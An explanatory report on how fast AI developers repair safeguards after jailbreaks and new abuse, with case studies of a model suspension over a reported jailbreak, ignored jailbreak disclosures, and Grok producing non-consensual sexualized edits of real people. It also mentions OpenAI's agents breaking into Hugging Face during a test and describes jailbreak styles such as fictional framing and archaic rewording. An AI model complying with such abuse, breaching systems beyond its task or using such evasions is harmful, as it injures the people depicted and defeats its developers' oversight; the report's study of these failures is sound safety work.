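# How quickly AI safeguards are updated when misuse changes

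## What is update latency in an AI safeguard?

Update latency is the time between the first case of a new kind of misuse and the point when a working fix protects users. Misuse means asking a chatbot or an AI agent for help with something its developer forbids, such as fraud, malware or weapons. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse of a deployed system, from training the model to banning accounts.

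Developers have to keep updating safeguards because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a system to do what its safeguards should block, and harmful uses that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If so, preventing misuse depends a good deal on how fast a developer can repair a safeguard after it fails. That speed depends on which part of the system has to change.

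### Where the safeguards sit

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. People or other AI models rate its answers, and the developer uses those ratings to teach it to refuse harmful requests. This works well, but not well enough to rely on alone. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI collected prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models, and ran them with every other safeguard switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, so about one in twelve got through. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, though Sol's score is low partly because the attackers had practised on models of its kind.

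Developers therefore put guard models around the main model. These are separate AI models that read requests or answers and decide whether to block them. Most are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in this case allowed and blocked. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), such monitors are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. OpenAI runs its guards in two tiers. A fast classifier scans every conversation for dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and passes whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model. The reasoning model checks the answer against a detailed list of threats and blocks it if necessary. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these look suspicious, the system pauses the answer while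 another check runs.

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so developers look for it by analysing traffic afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries to find accounts whose behaviour looks harmful only in aggregate. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cautions that such monitoring catches some bad behaviour but has substantial limitations.

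Outermost are measures against people rather than against requests: warnings, restrictions and bans, along with vetting for users who want the most sensitive abilities.

### What a fix has to change

The smallest fix is a new entry on a blocklist. For example, Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Adding a fingerprint requires no training and takes effect as soon as the updated list reaches the servers. It is also the narrowest fix, since it catches only material on the list.

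Changing a threshold is nearly as quick. Guards usually score each request, and the operator chooses the score above which to block it. Finding out how many legitimate users a new threshold would block takes longer.

Some guards take a written policy as input along with each request, so updating the policy only requires editing text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a free guard model of this type, contrasts it with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples without access to the policy behind the labels. Changing a traditional classifier's policy therefore requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI reports that it updates policies for its internal version in less time than retraining a classifier would take. However, this approach uses more computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands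 of good examples can still be more accurate.

A team can also change the guard model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This requires examples of the new misuse, examples of harmless requests that resemble it, a training run, and tests to check that the guard has not become worse at anything else. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle at Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose guard screens traffic for business customers. The guard is small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and each update starts from about 4,000 newly generated examples. Classifiers that read activations need extra work because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore has to train and tune a separate set for each main model it releases.

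The main model's weights are the slowest to change. Ming and colleagues call refusal training expensive to update and give this as one reason companies use separate guards. The same weights also produce everything else the model does, so a change aimed at one jailbreak can alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks, which the developer then has to retest. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows a higher grade when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch.

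This order has exceptions, because a developer can do slow work in advance. Before release, OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, so it now only has to switch that boundary on for accounts that look risky.

### New forms and new harms

A video game forum might have a guard that blocks posts explaining how to cheat in the game. If a user posts the usual cheat instructions as a ballad and the guard lets them through, that is a new form, meaning a known harm expressed in a way the guard does not detect. If people start posting fake reviews of the game in plain English, that is a new harm, meaning a kind of abuse the guard was never designed to block.

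Sangfor encountered both new forms of misuse and new harms. One new form was rewriting forbidden requests in classical Chinese. One new harm was help with gambling. In the example Ming and colleagues give, a bank noticed that such requests were passing the guard. Gambling was a new harm for this guard because what counts as new depends on the rules the operator wants to enforce. Another of Sangfor's additions was misinformation about which country a territory belongs to, a category that reflects Chinese content rules and would not appear on many Western lists.

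New forms of misuse and new harms require different fixes. For a new form, the team can take harmful and harmless requests it already has and rewrite them all in the new style, so that the guard learns to ignore the style. For a new harm, the team needs new examples, and someone has to decide where to draw the line, for example between coaching a gambler and discussing gambling addiction.

New harms can also be harder to notice. A common way to detect misuse automatically is to look for unusual inputs. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that retrains itself when it detects such inputs. It reacted to all three of their new forms but only one of the three new harms, because requests involving the other two looked like ordinary traffic.

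### Misses, false positives and the threshold

A guard can let through a harmful request (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Adjusting the decision threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free guard model that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the scores to decide, for example, what to send to human reviewers.

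Suppose that an invented guard scores 1,000 requests from 0 to 1, and that 100 of them are harmful.

| Block at or above | Harmful, blocked | Misses | False positives | Harmless, allowed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 890 | 77.8 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 840 | 72.0 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 250 | 650 | 43.8 |

The F1 score in the last column has a maximum of 100 and falls as misses or false positives increase. It is twice the number of harmful requests blocked, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false positives, then multiplied by 100. In the top row, that is 140 divided by 180, times 100, or 77.8.

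F1 weights misses and false positives equally, but developers often do not. Someone guarding against biological weapons might well choose the bottom row. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. So updating a safeguard may well mean blocking fewer requests.

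F1 also depends on the mix of requests in the test, which matters when comparing published scores. Before its updates, Sangfor's guard missed 57% of the harmful gambling requests in its test set and wrongly blocked 18% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 52. On requests framed as role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones, and its F1 was still 84. That score is high because the role-play set had about two harmful requests for every harmless one, as the published rates imply. With the mix in the table above, where nine requests in ten are harmless, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 24.

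### From first misuse to a working fix

Update latency starts when someone first succeeds with the new misuse. Usually nobody at the company knows this has happened, and the date may never become known.

The next step is detection, which relies on reports from customers, hired testers and outside researchers. Some systems also search traffic automatically. Sangfor's system compares each conversation with the guard's training examples, groups those that are unusually far from them, and sends a group to a human only once it contains at least 30 conversations. This threshold keeps noise away from reviewers, but it also means that a new harm must appear about 30 times before the system flags it. Detection can be slow even inside a leading laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a week after it happened. OpenAI's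 own AI agents had carried it out during a test, so this was not misuse by a user, but the delay in detection is similar.

Someone then has to confirm that the problem is real and decide how urgent it is. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak before working on a fix. Anthropic proposes to grade jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them.

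After triage, the team collects or generates examples and then builds the fix by training a guard or redrafting a policy. Retraining a guard can also involve a lot of drafting. For the biology update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its classifier's constitution, the written rules used to generate training data, and consulted experts inside and outside the company before retraining the classifier.

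Testing has to cover the safeguard's old abilities as well as the new one. Sangfor's system releases an update only if it reaches an F1 of 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning the jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing to make sure that the company's defences still cover them. If a test fails, the team goes back to its examples, so the stages do not always run in order.

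The last step is to release the fix and get it into every product that uses the guard. A company may sell one model through its own app, a programming interface and several cloud providers, which may not all be updated on the same day. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier after a suspension, it gave a date for its own products but said only that the model would return to cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Outside developers can lag further behind if they build on a fixed version of a guard. In June 2026, OpenAI was still publishing documentation for a moderation model whose version dates from September 2024.

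Published figures rarely cover this whole span. They tend to start at confirmation, because that is the first moment a company can record. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's guard adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, counting from when staff begin to confirm the failure. Anthropic likewise promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity". The time before confirmation can easily be longer than the time after it. If a new kind of abuse runs for ten days before a customer complains, and the repair then takes 16 hours, the update latency is 256 hours. Hearing the complaint a day earlier would save 24 hours, while halving the repair time would save 8.

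## How long do AI developers take to fix a known jailbreak?

For most jailbreaks, nobody outside the company can tell how long a fix took. Measuring that time requires three dates: when the developer received the report, when it deployed a change, and when someone else confirmed that the change worked. Developers seldom publish all three. The four public cases below, from 2025 and 2026, include at least some of these dates.

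| Case | Report | Fix | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jailbreaks that worked on most major chatbots | 6 March to 8 April 2025, depending on the company | Some companies changed their services, dates unknown | None on record |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | October 2025 | Unknown; only an automated reply | None on record |
| Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | New classifier, in service from 1 July 2026 | US government testers, according to Anthropic |
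| "Inception" jailbreak of Claude | Date unknown; public by July 2026 | Marked "resolved", date unknown | The finder says it still worked in November 2026 |

The Fable 5 case has by far the fullest record, but it is also the least typical, because the US government stepped in.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 went on general release with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

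Claims of jailbreaks followed almost at once. One came from an AI hacker, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Another, which had much larger consequences, came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, officials heard within days of the release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model.

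On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. It used export controls, which CNAS says no one had used to restrict an AI model before. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model became available again on July 1.

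Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, it says, the model may still give information, but with too little detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique, so the classifier may perform differently on variations that Amazon's researchers never tried.

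The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says it will work to reduce these mistaken blocks.

### Was it a jailbreak at all?

The people involved never agreed on what Amazon had found. The administration described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic at first called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only "verbal evidence". After its review, Anthropic said that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit.

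Katie Moussouris rejected the word "jailbreak". She runs the company Luta Security and helped establish bug bounties, the programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the technology news site Techzine, she said that she was the only outside expert to have read the report, and that it described the standard defensive work of finding, fixing and testing vulnerabilities. She was among more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders who signed an open letter asking Washington to reverse the order. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes on his programming blog, she argues that nobody can remove the ability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". The new classifier's side effects lend some support to her argument.

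CNAS took no side on how serious the flaw was, but criticized the government for having no settled process for finding out. It also reports that the order came after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model", a detail missing from Anthropic's timeline. By that account, officials expected action within days at most on a finding that the company considered minor.

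Part of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's safety margin. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The first is prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. The second is "high-risk dual use", such as breaking into systems or developing exploits. Security professionals do this work legitimately every day, but Anthropic aims to block it because it can't yet tell who is asking. The third, "low-risk dual use", includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging and installing patches.

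The margin covers a large fraction of low-risk requests, which Anthropic doesn't regard as very worrying, and some benign ones. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a dangerous request needs a better disguise to pass. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier and still produce only output that Anthropic has little objection to releasing. The company says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor type. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors. If that is right, Amazon's researchers did bypass a safeguard, and Moussouris was also right that the output they got was routine.

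The exploit code fits this account less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet the model wrote code demonstrating one. The code may have been closer to a test script than to a weapon, as Techzine's description suggests. Either way, Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, which is a good reason to think the harm was small, but not that the safeguard worked as intended.

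### Why 18 days is not the repair time

The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, but this figure mostly measures things other than the time Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. During that period the company had to obtain the evidence, compare Fable 5 with other models, argue about severity, train the classifier, have it tested and wait for the government's permission. Its timeline omits how long the training took, when the classifier was ready and when Amazon's researchers first found the technique, so the time from discovery to fix can't be calculated from it.

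The suspension also changed Anthropic's incentives. A model normally stays online while its developer works on a fix, so anyone who knows the jailbreak can keep using it. This model was offline, so a slow fix exposed nobody to misuse, but each day offline hurt Anthropic's business. The company was preparing to go public, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, pointed out that investors now had to consider the risk of a government shutting down its product. A company in that position will probably assign far more people to fixing a jailbreak than it would after an ordinary report.

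How long the fix took depends on what counts as a fix. It took three days from release, until June 12, if switching the model off counts, and 22 days, until July 1, if users must still have a working product.

### Fifty days' notice in 2025

An earlier case involved no government order. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports of security flaws and passes them on to the affected companies. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many chatbots. One, which its finder named Inception, relied on a fictional framing and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The center rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own, but it was concerned that so many systems shared the same weakness.

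It notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025; Meta on March 18; and X on April 8. It published on April 25, giving the first five companies 50 days' notice and X 17.

It is hard to tell whether they used that time. According to the notice, various vendors had responded and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But of the seven companies with their own entries, only DeepSeek has a statement on file. In it, dated March 27, DeepSeek calls the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promises to keep improving the model's protection. The status of the other six is "unknown". The 50 days are therefore the time from notification to publication, and some companies may have finished a fix long before then, while others may never have started one.

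A fix at one company doesn't necessarily help users of another. A jailbreak that works on several services has to be fixed separately on each, and the fixes can come at different times. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, experts found that it was vulnerable to jailbreaks that other developers had patched long before, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*.

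Outside testers have found some jailbreaks within hours. CNAS mentions one such jailbreak, a universal one that the UK's AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CNAS gives a date for the discovery but not for the fix, and doesn't say whether the institute was able to test the fixed version. Developers may well have this information. OpenAI, for example, reproduces reported jailbreaks and later reruns old ones against its defenses, so it should know fairly precisely when each stopped working.

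### Reports that go nowhere

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training program MATS, found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now called SpaceXAI. He emailed the company's address for reporting problems with its models and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), published ten months later, he writes that he received only an automated response. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way of knowing.

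A complaint about Anthropic from December 2026 is more puzzling, because the company did respond at first. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology news site, describes a researcher who worked with staff of the CERT Coordination Center and in July described seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says he told Anthropic about those two and the company marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic went public (on November 19, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026), he tried one of them again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

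This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account of one researcher's single retest. If it is accurate, a jailbreak was working about four months after its finder had described it in public. The delay could be 20 months, because this is probably the jailbreak that the CERT Coordination Center sent to Anthropic in March 2025. The researcher calls it Inception, and the center was involved in both cases.

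This could have an innocent explanation. "Resolved" might have meant only that someone had closed the ticket, or the fix might have worked on the models of the time but not carried over to a newer one. The researcher was less charitable, saying, according to iGuRu.gr, that even the most basic blocklist would have been enough. That is plausible for the exact wording he used, but a blocklist would do little against anyone who rephrased it.

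### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

Software companies usually have a standard channel for reporting security flaws, but jailbreaks tend to fall outside it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, covers technical vulnerabilities in its information systems, such as misconfigurations. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is a different kind of problem.

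As of August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even resolved ones.

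After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, with looser rules. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an agreement. Finders can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other companies that have the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the two programs differ more because of outside pressure than because of the size of the risk. It's hard to see another explanation, since the risk from biological weapons is no smaller.

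Google, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs or have no such program. Google instead points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons. They could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method, and they got no confirmation that anyone had received the report.

Google says that problems like jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure program is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google may mean making the model itself robust, which is slow and possibly endless, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave may mean adding examples to a guard model, which is a much smaller job. A company can add the examples while it works on robustness, but only if it hears about the jailbreak.

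Poor reporting channels probably delay fixes. Someone who finds a jailbreak but won't sign an agreement may post the method on social media, where attackers can read it as soon as the developer does. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes other people who keep new jailbreaks secret so they can use them before companies fix them. Better channels might persuade frustrated researchers to report what they find, but they wouldn't persuade people who want to misuse a model.

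Even well-connected testers have little say in the timing of fixes. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers before release. In his experience, the companies listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. He and Barton-Cooper also suggest that companies may stay silent because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them later. They offer no case in which this happened, and this explanation is harder to check than their description of the channels. Both also have a professional interest in better treatment for people who find jailbreaks.

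### Deciding which jailbreaks are urgent

A developer that receives many reports has to rank them. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the sum of the scores determines its level.

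| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | Output at the level of an expert, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
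| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 with no further assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, that would have been serious. Finding it today would give a capability gain of zero, because every scanner already detects it.

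If every model that Anthropic tested could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers, the jailbreak added little or no capability and would probably rank as informational under this rule. Yet the government had restricted two models over it. Anthropic wrote the scale after that dispute and had an obvious interest in the result, but measuring harm against what attackers can already do is still a sensible principle.

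Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it, which gives some protection against grading a jailbreak too low. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already produced a dangerous new vulnerability or becomes much worse when combined with another. This only helps if the underlying scores are fair, and the developer assigns those too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but warn that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to understate what testers find.

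On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while one that is already public gets the full score. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it could have the unintended effect that a researcher who reports privately waits longer for a fix than one who posts the method online. Researchers who notice this may decide to post publicly instead.

CNAS proposes a different set of axes and would have two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, do the grading instead. They would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Three of the axes roughly match Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could get hold of the method. CNAS adds a fourth, depth, which separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from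 those that survive a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent. This seems useful, since a real cyberattack usually takes many steps.

The severity level is supposed to determine how fast the developer responds. Anthropic promises immediate action only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For lower levels, it gives no target in hours or days.

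### Deadlines to report and deadlines to fix

A deadline for reporting an incident doesn't require a developer to fix anything by then, so a company could report a jailbreak promptly and leave it open for months. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government "quickly" of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. This promise is voluntary and sets no deadline, and it commits Anthropic to speed in investigating and notifying but not in fixing.

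Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that developers were setting their own timelines for fixing jailbreaks. They mention mandatory timelines only as something regulators might build later, once an independent clearinghouse collects jailbreak reports and publishes how long each model's developer takes to act on them. The Fable 5 order worked somewhat like a deadline, but no rule had announced it in advance, and Anthropic could hardly have planned for it.

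In software security, the threat of publication has long pressed companies to fix flaws without a legal deadline. Whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for a limited period, traditionally a few months, and may then publish it whether or not the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same practice for jailbreaks, with the harmful details withheld. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released a first tool for this, FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center. It depends on developers' willingness to engage. In 2025, the center gave five companies 50 days' notice, and only one sent a statement.

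## How long do they take when a new kind of abuse appears?

Some abuse needs no jailbreak because the product complies when users ask directly. The developer then has to decide whether to forbid something it has been allowing, and build a way to block it. Either step can cause a delay, and outsiders often can't tell which one did.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok in huge numbers to undress people in photographs. Grok's developer, xAI, started investigating on December 28. It took 11 days to put a first technical block in place and 17 days to extend the block to every version of Grok. Two weeks after that, reporters could still get sexualized edits. Most of these dates are public because the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs X, and published them in *Commissioner-initiated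 complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

### How the abuse grew

Users could tag the @Grok account in a thread on X, and it would reply publicly in the thread. They could also use a private chatbot inside X, or a separate Grok app and website.

xAI gave the @Grok account the ability to create images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. By May, cases were surfacing of people using it to remove women's clothes. In July, xAI brought in a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face. Then, on December 23 and 24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

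The surge in abuse began within days. The button can't fully explain it, because the button sent users to Grok's website, while most of the reported abuse went through the @Grok account. People probably also copied each other, since anyone reading a thread could see both the request and the result.

The New York Times, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 images, classed 12,995 as sexualized,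 and scaled up that share. Its estimate covers 11 days and includes men and children, which probably explains much of the difference. About 23,000 of the images showed children, as Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Both totals are extrapolations, but even by the lower one, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so a delay of a few days allowed a lot of harm.

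### What the companies did, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cases of Grok undressing women in photographs surface |
| December 23–24, 2025 | xAI adds the "Edit Image" button |
| December 28, 2025 | X Corp. starts its crisis protocol, and both companies begin searching for abusive images |
| January 8, 2026 | xAI blocks sexualized edits of identifiable people through @Grok and limits the account's image generation to paying subscribers |
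| January 14, 2026 | xAI extends the block to the chatbot inside X and to the separate app and website |
| By March 19, 2026 | Only paying subscribers can use the Imagine feature in the app and on the website |
| June 11, 2026 | Canada's privacy regulator finds that the companies have not shown that their safeguards work |

The companies first searched for abusive images, removed them and suspended some of the users responsible, while Grok kept producing new ones. X Corp. told the Canadian regulator that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That figure covers only one country, but it is tiny compared with the estimates of what Grok was producing.

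Critics immediately called the limit to paying subscribers "insulting" and "not effective", Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. The limit reduced the number of people who could use @Grok to make images, but left the button, the app and the website open to everyone.

On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". According to the German broadcaster DW, this applied to all users, including paying ones. X also announced further restrictions, but only in places where such content is illegal. The announcement doesn't quite match the companies' later statement to the Canadian regulator that the @Grok account had by then been blocked from producing such images for six days.

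### Did the abuse fall?

Images of people in minimal attire became much less common on the public @Grok account by mid-January. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analyzed more than 20,000 images that the account made between December 25 and January 1. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) put the share showing people in minimal attire at 53%. Its follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), put the share below 10% by January 13–14. That second sample ended on the day xAI extended the block, so most of the fall must have come earlier. This timing fits the date the companies gave the Canadian regulator, but the limit to paying subscribers started on that date too and may have caused some of the drop.

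AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app would make far more explicit images than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that an overwhelming majority of the user-made content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity.

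Reuters ran the most direct test, which the Irish Examiner published as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put the people in sexualized or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between January 14 and 16, though some of those may have come before the extended block was fully working. On January 27 and 28, it still complied in 29 of 43 attempts (67%). With so few attempts, the drop could be due to chance.

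In March, X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that, by its own measure, "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The office was unimpressed because X Corp. did not say what number had halved. xAI had no figures for the separate Grok app and website, and said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes there. Without a reliable count, a company can't know when its fix has worked, so nobody can say when the update latency ended.

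In June, 165 days after the companies began their response, the office still considered the complaint unresolved. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that remained on the platform. Those could be old images that nobody had removed, so they are weaker evidence that the block was failing than the Reuters test is.

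### Engineering or decision?

The companies gave the Canadian regulator a technical explanation, saying that "adversarial users" had deliberately used innocent-sounding words to get around their safeguards. This is plausible as a partial explanation, because xAI's filters included classifiers that check for specific words, such as "child", and users can reword a request to avoid them. xAI said it was now testing a system that considers a request's context, which is a bigger job than adding words to a list.

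But the Reuters reporters didn't disguise their requests. One told Grok he wanted to embarrass a shy colleague who would hate the picture, and Grok made it. The reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same requests, and all three refused. xAI's competitors had therefore already found ways to block these requests.

xAI could not have copied their safeguards overnight. It could, however, have switched off photo editing on December 28 and turned it back on when the block was ready, as Anthropic did, under a government order, with Fable 5. The Canadian regulator later recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards were good enough, and they replied that this wasn't warranted. Engineering may explain why a good filter took more than 11 days. It doesn't explain why the feature stayed on in the meantime.

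The six days between the first block and its extension are harder to classify. According to the regulator, xAI applied "these same preventative measures" to the other versions of Grok, so it had presumably done most of the design work by January 8. The versions differ technically, and fitting the block to each may have taken several days. xAI may also have begun with the public account because that was where the outcry was.

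Some images left xAI more to decide than others. Its acceptable use policy already banned sexualizing children and showing real people "in a pornographic manner", so for those images the company had made its decision long before and failed to enforce it. The policy was less clear about editing a picture of a clothed woman to put her in a bikini. Laws such as the US Take It Down Act could cover full nudity and explicit sex acts, but the Reuters reporters neither requested nor received images of that kind. The January 14 statement explicitly mentioned bikinis, so the company seems to have been clarifying a rule that its written policy had left vague.

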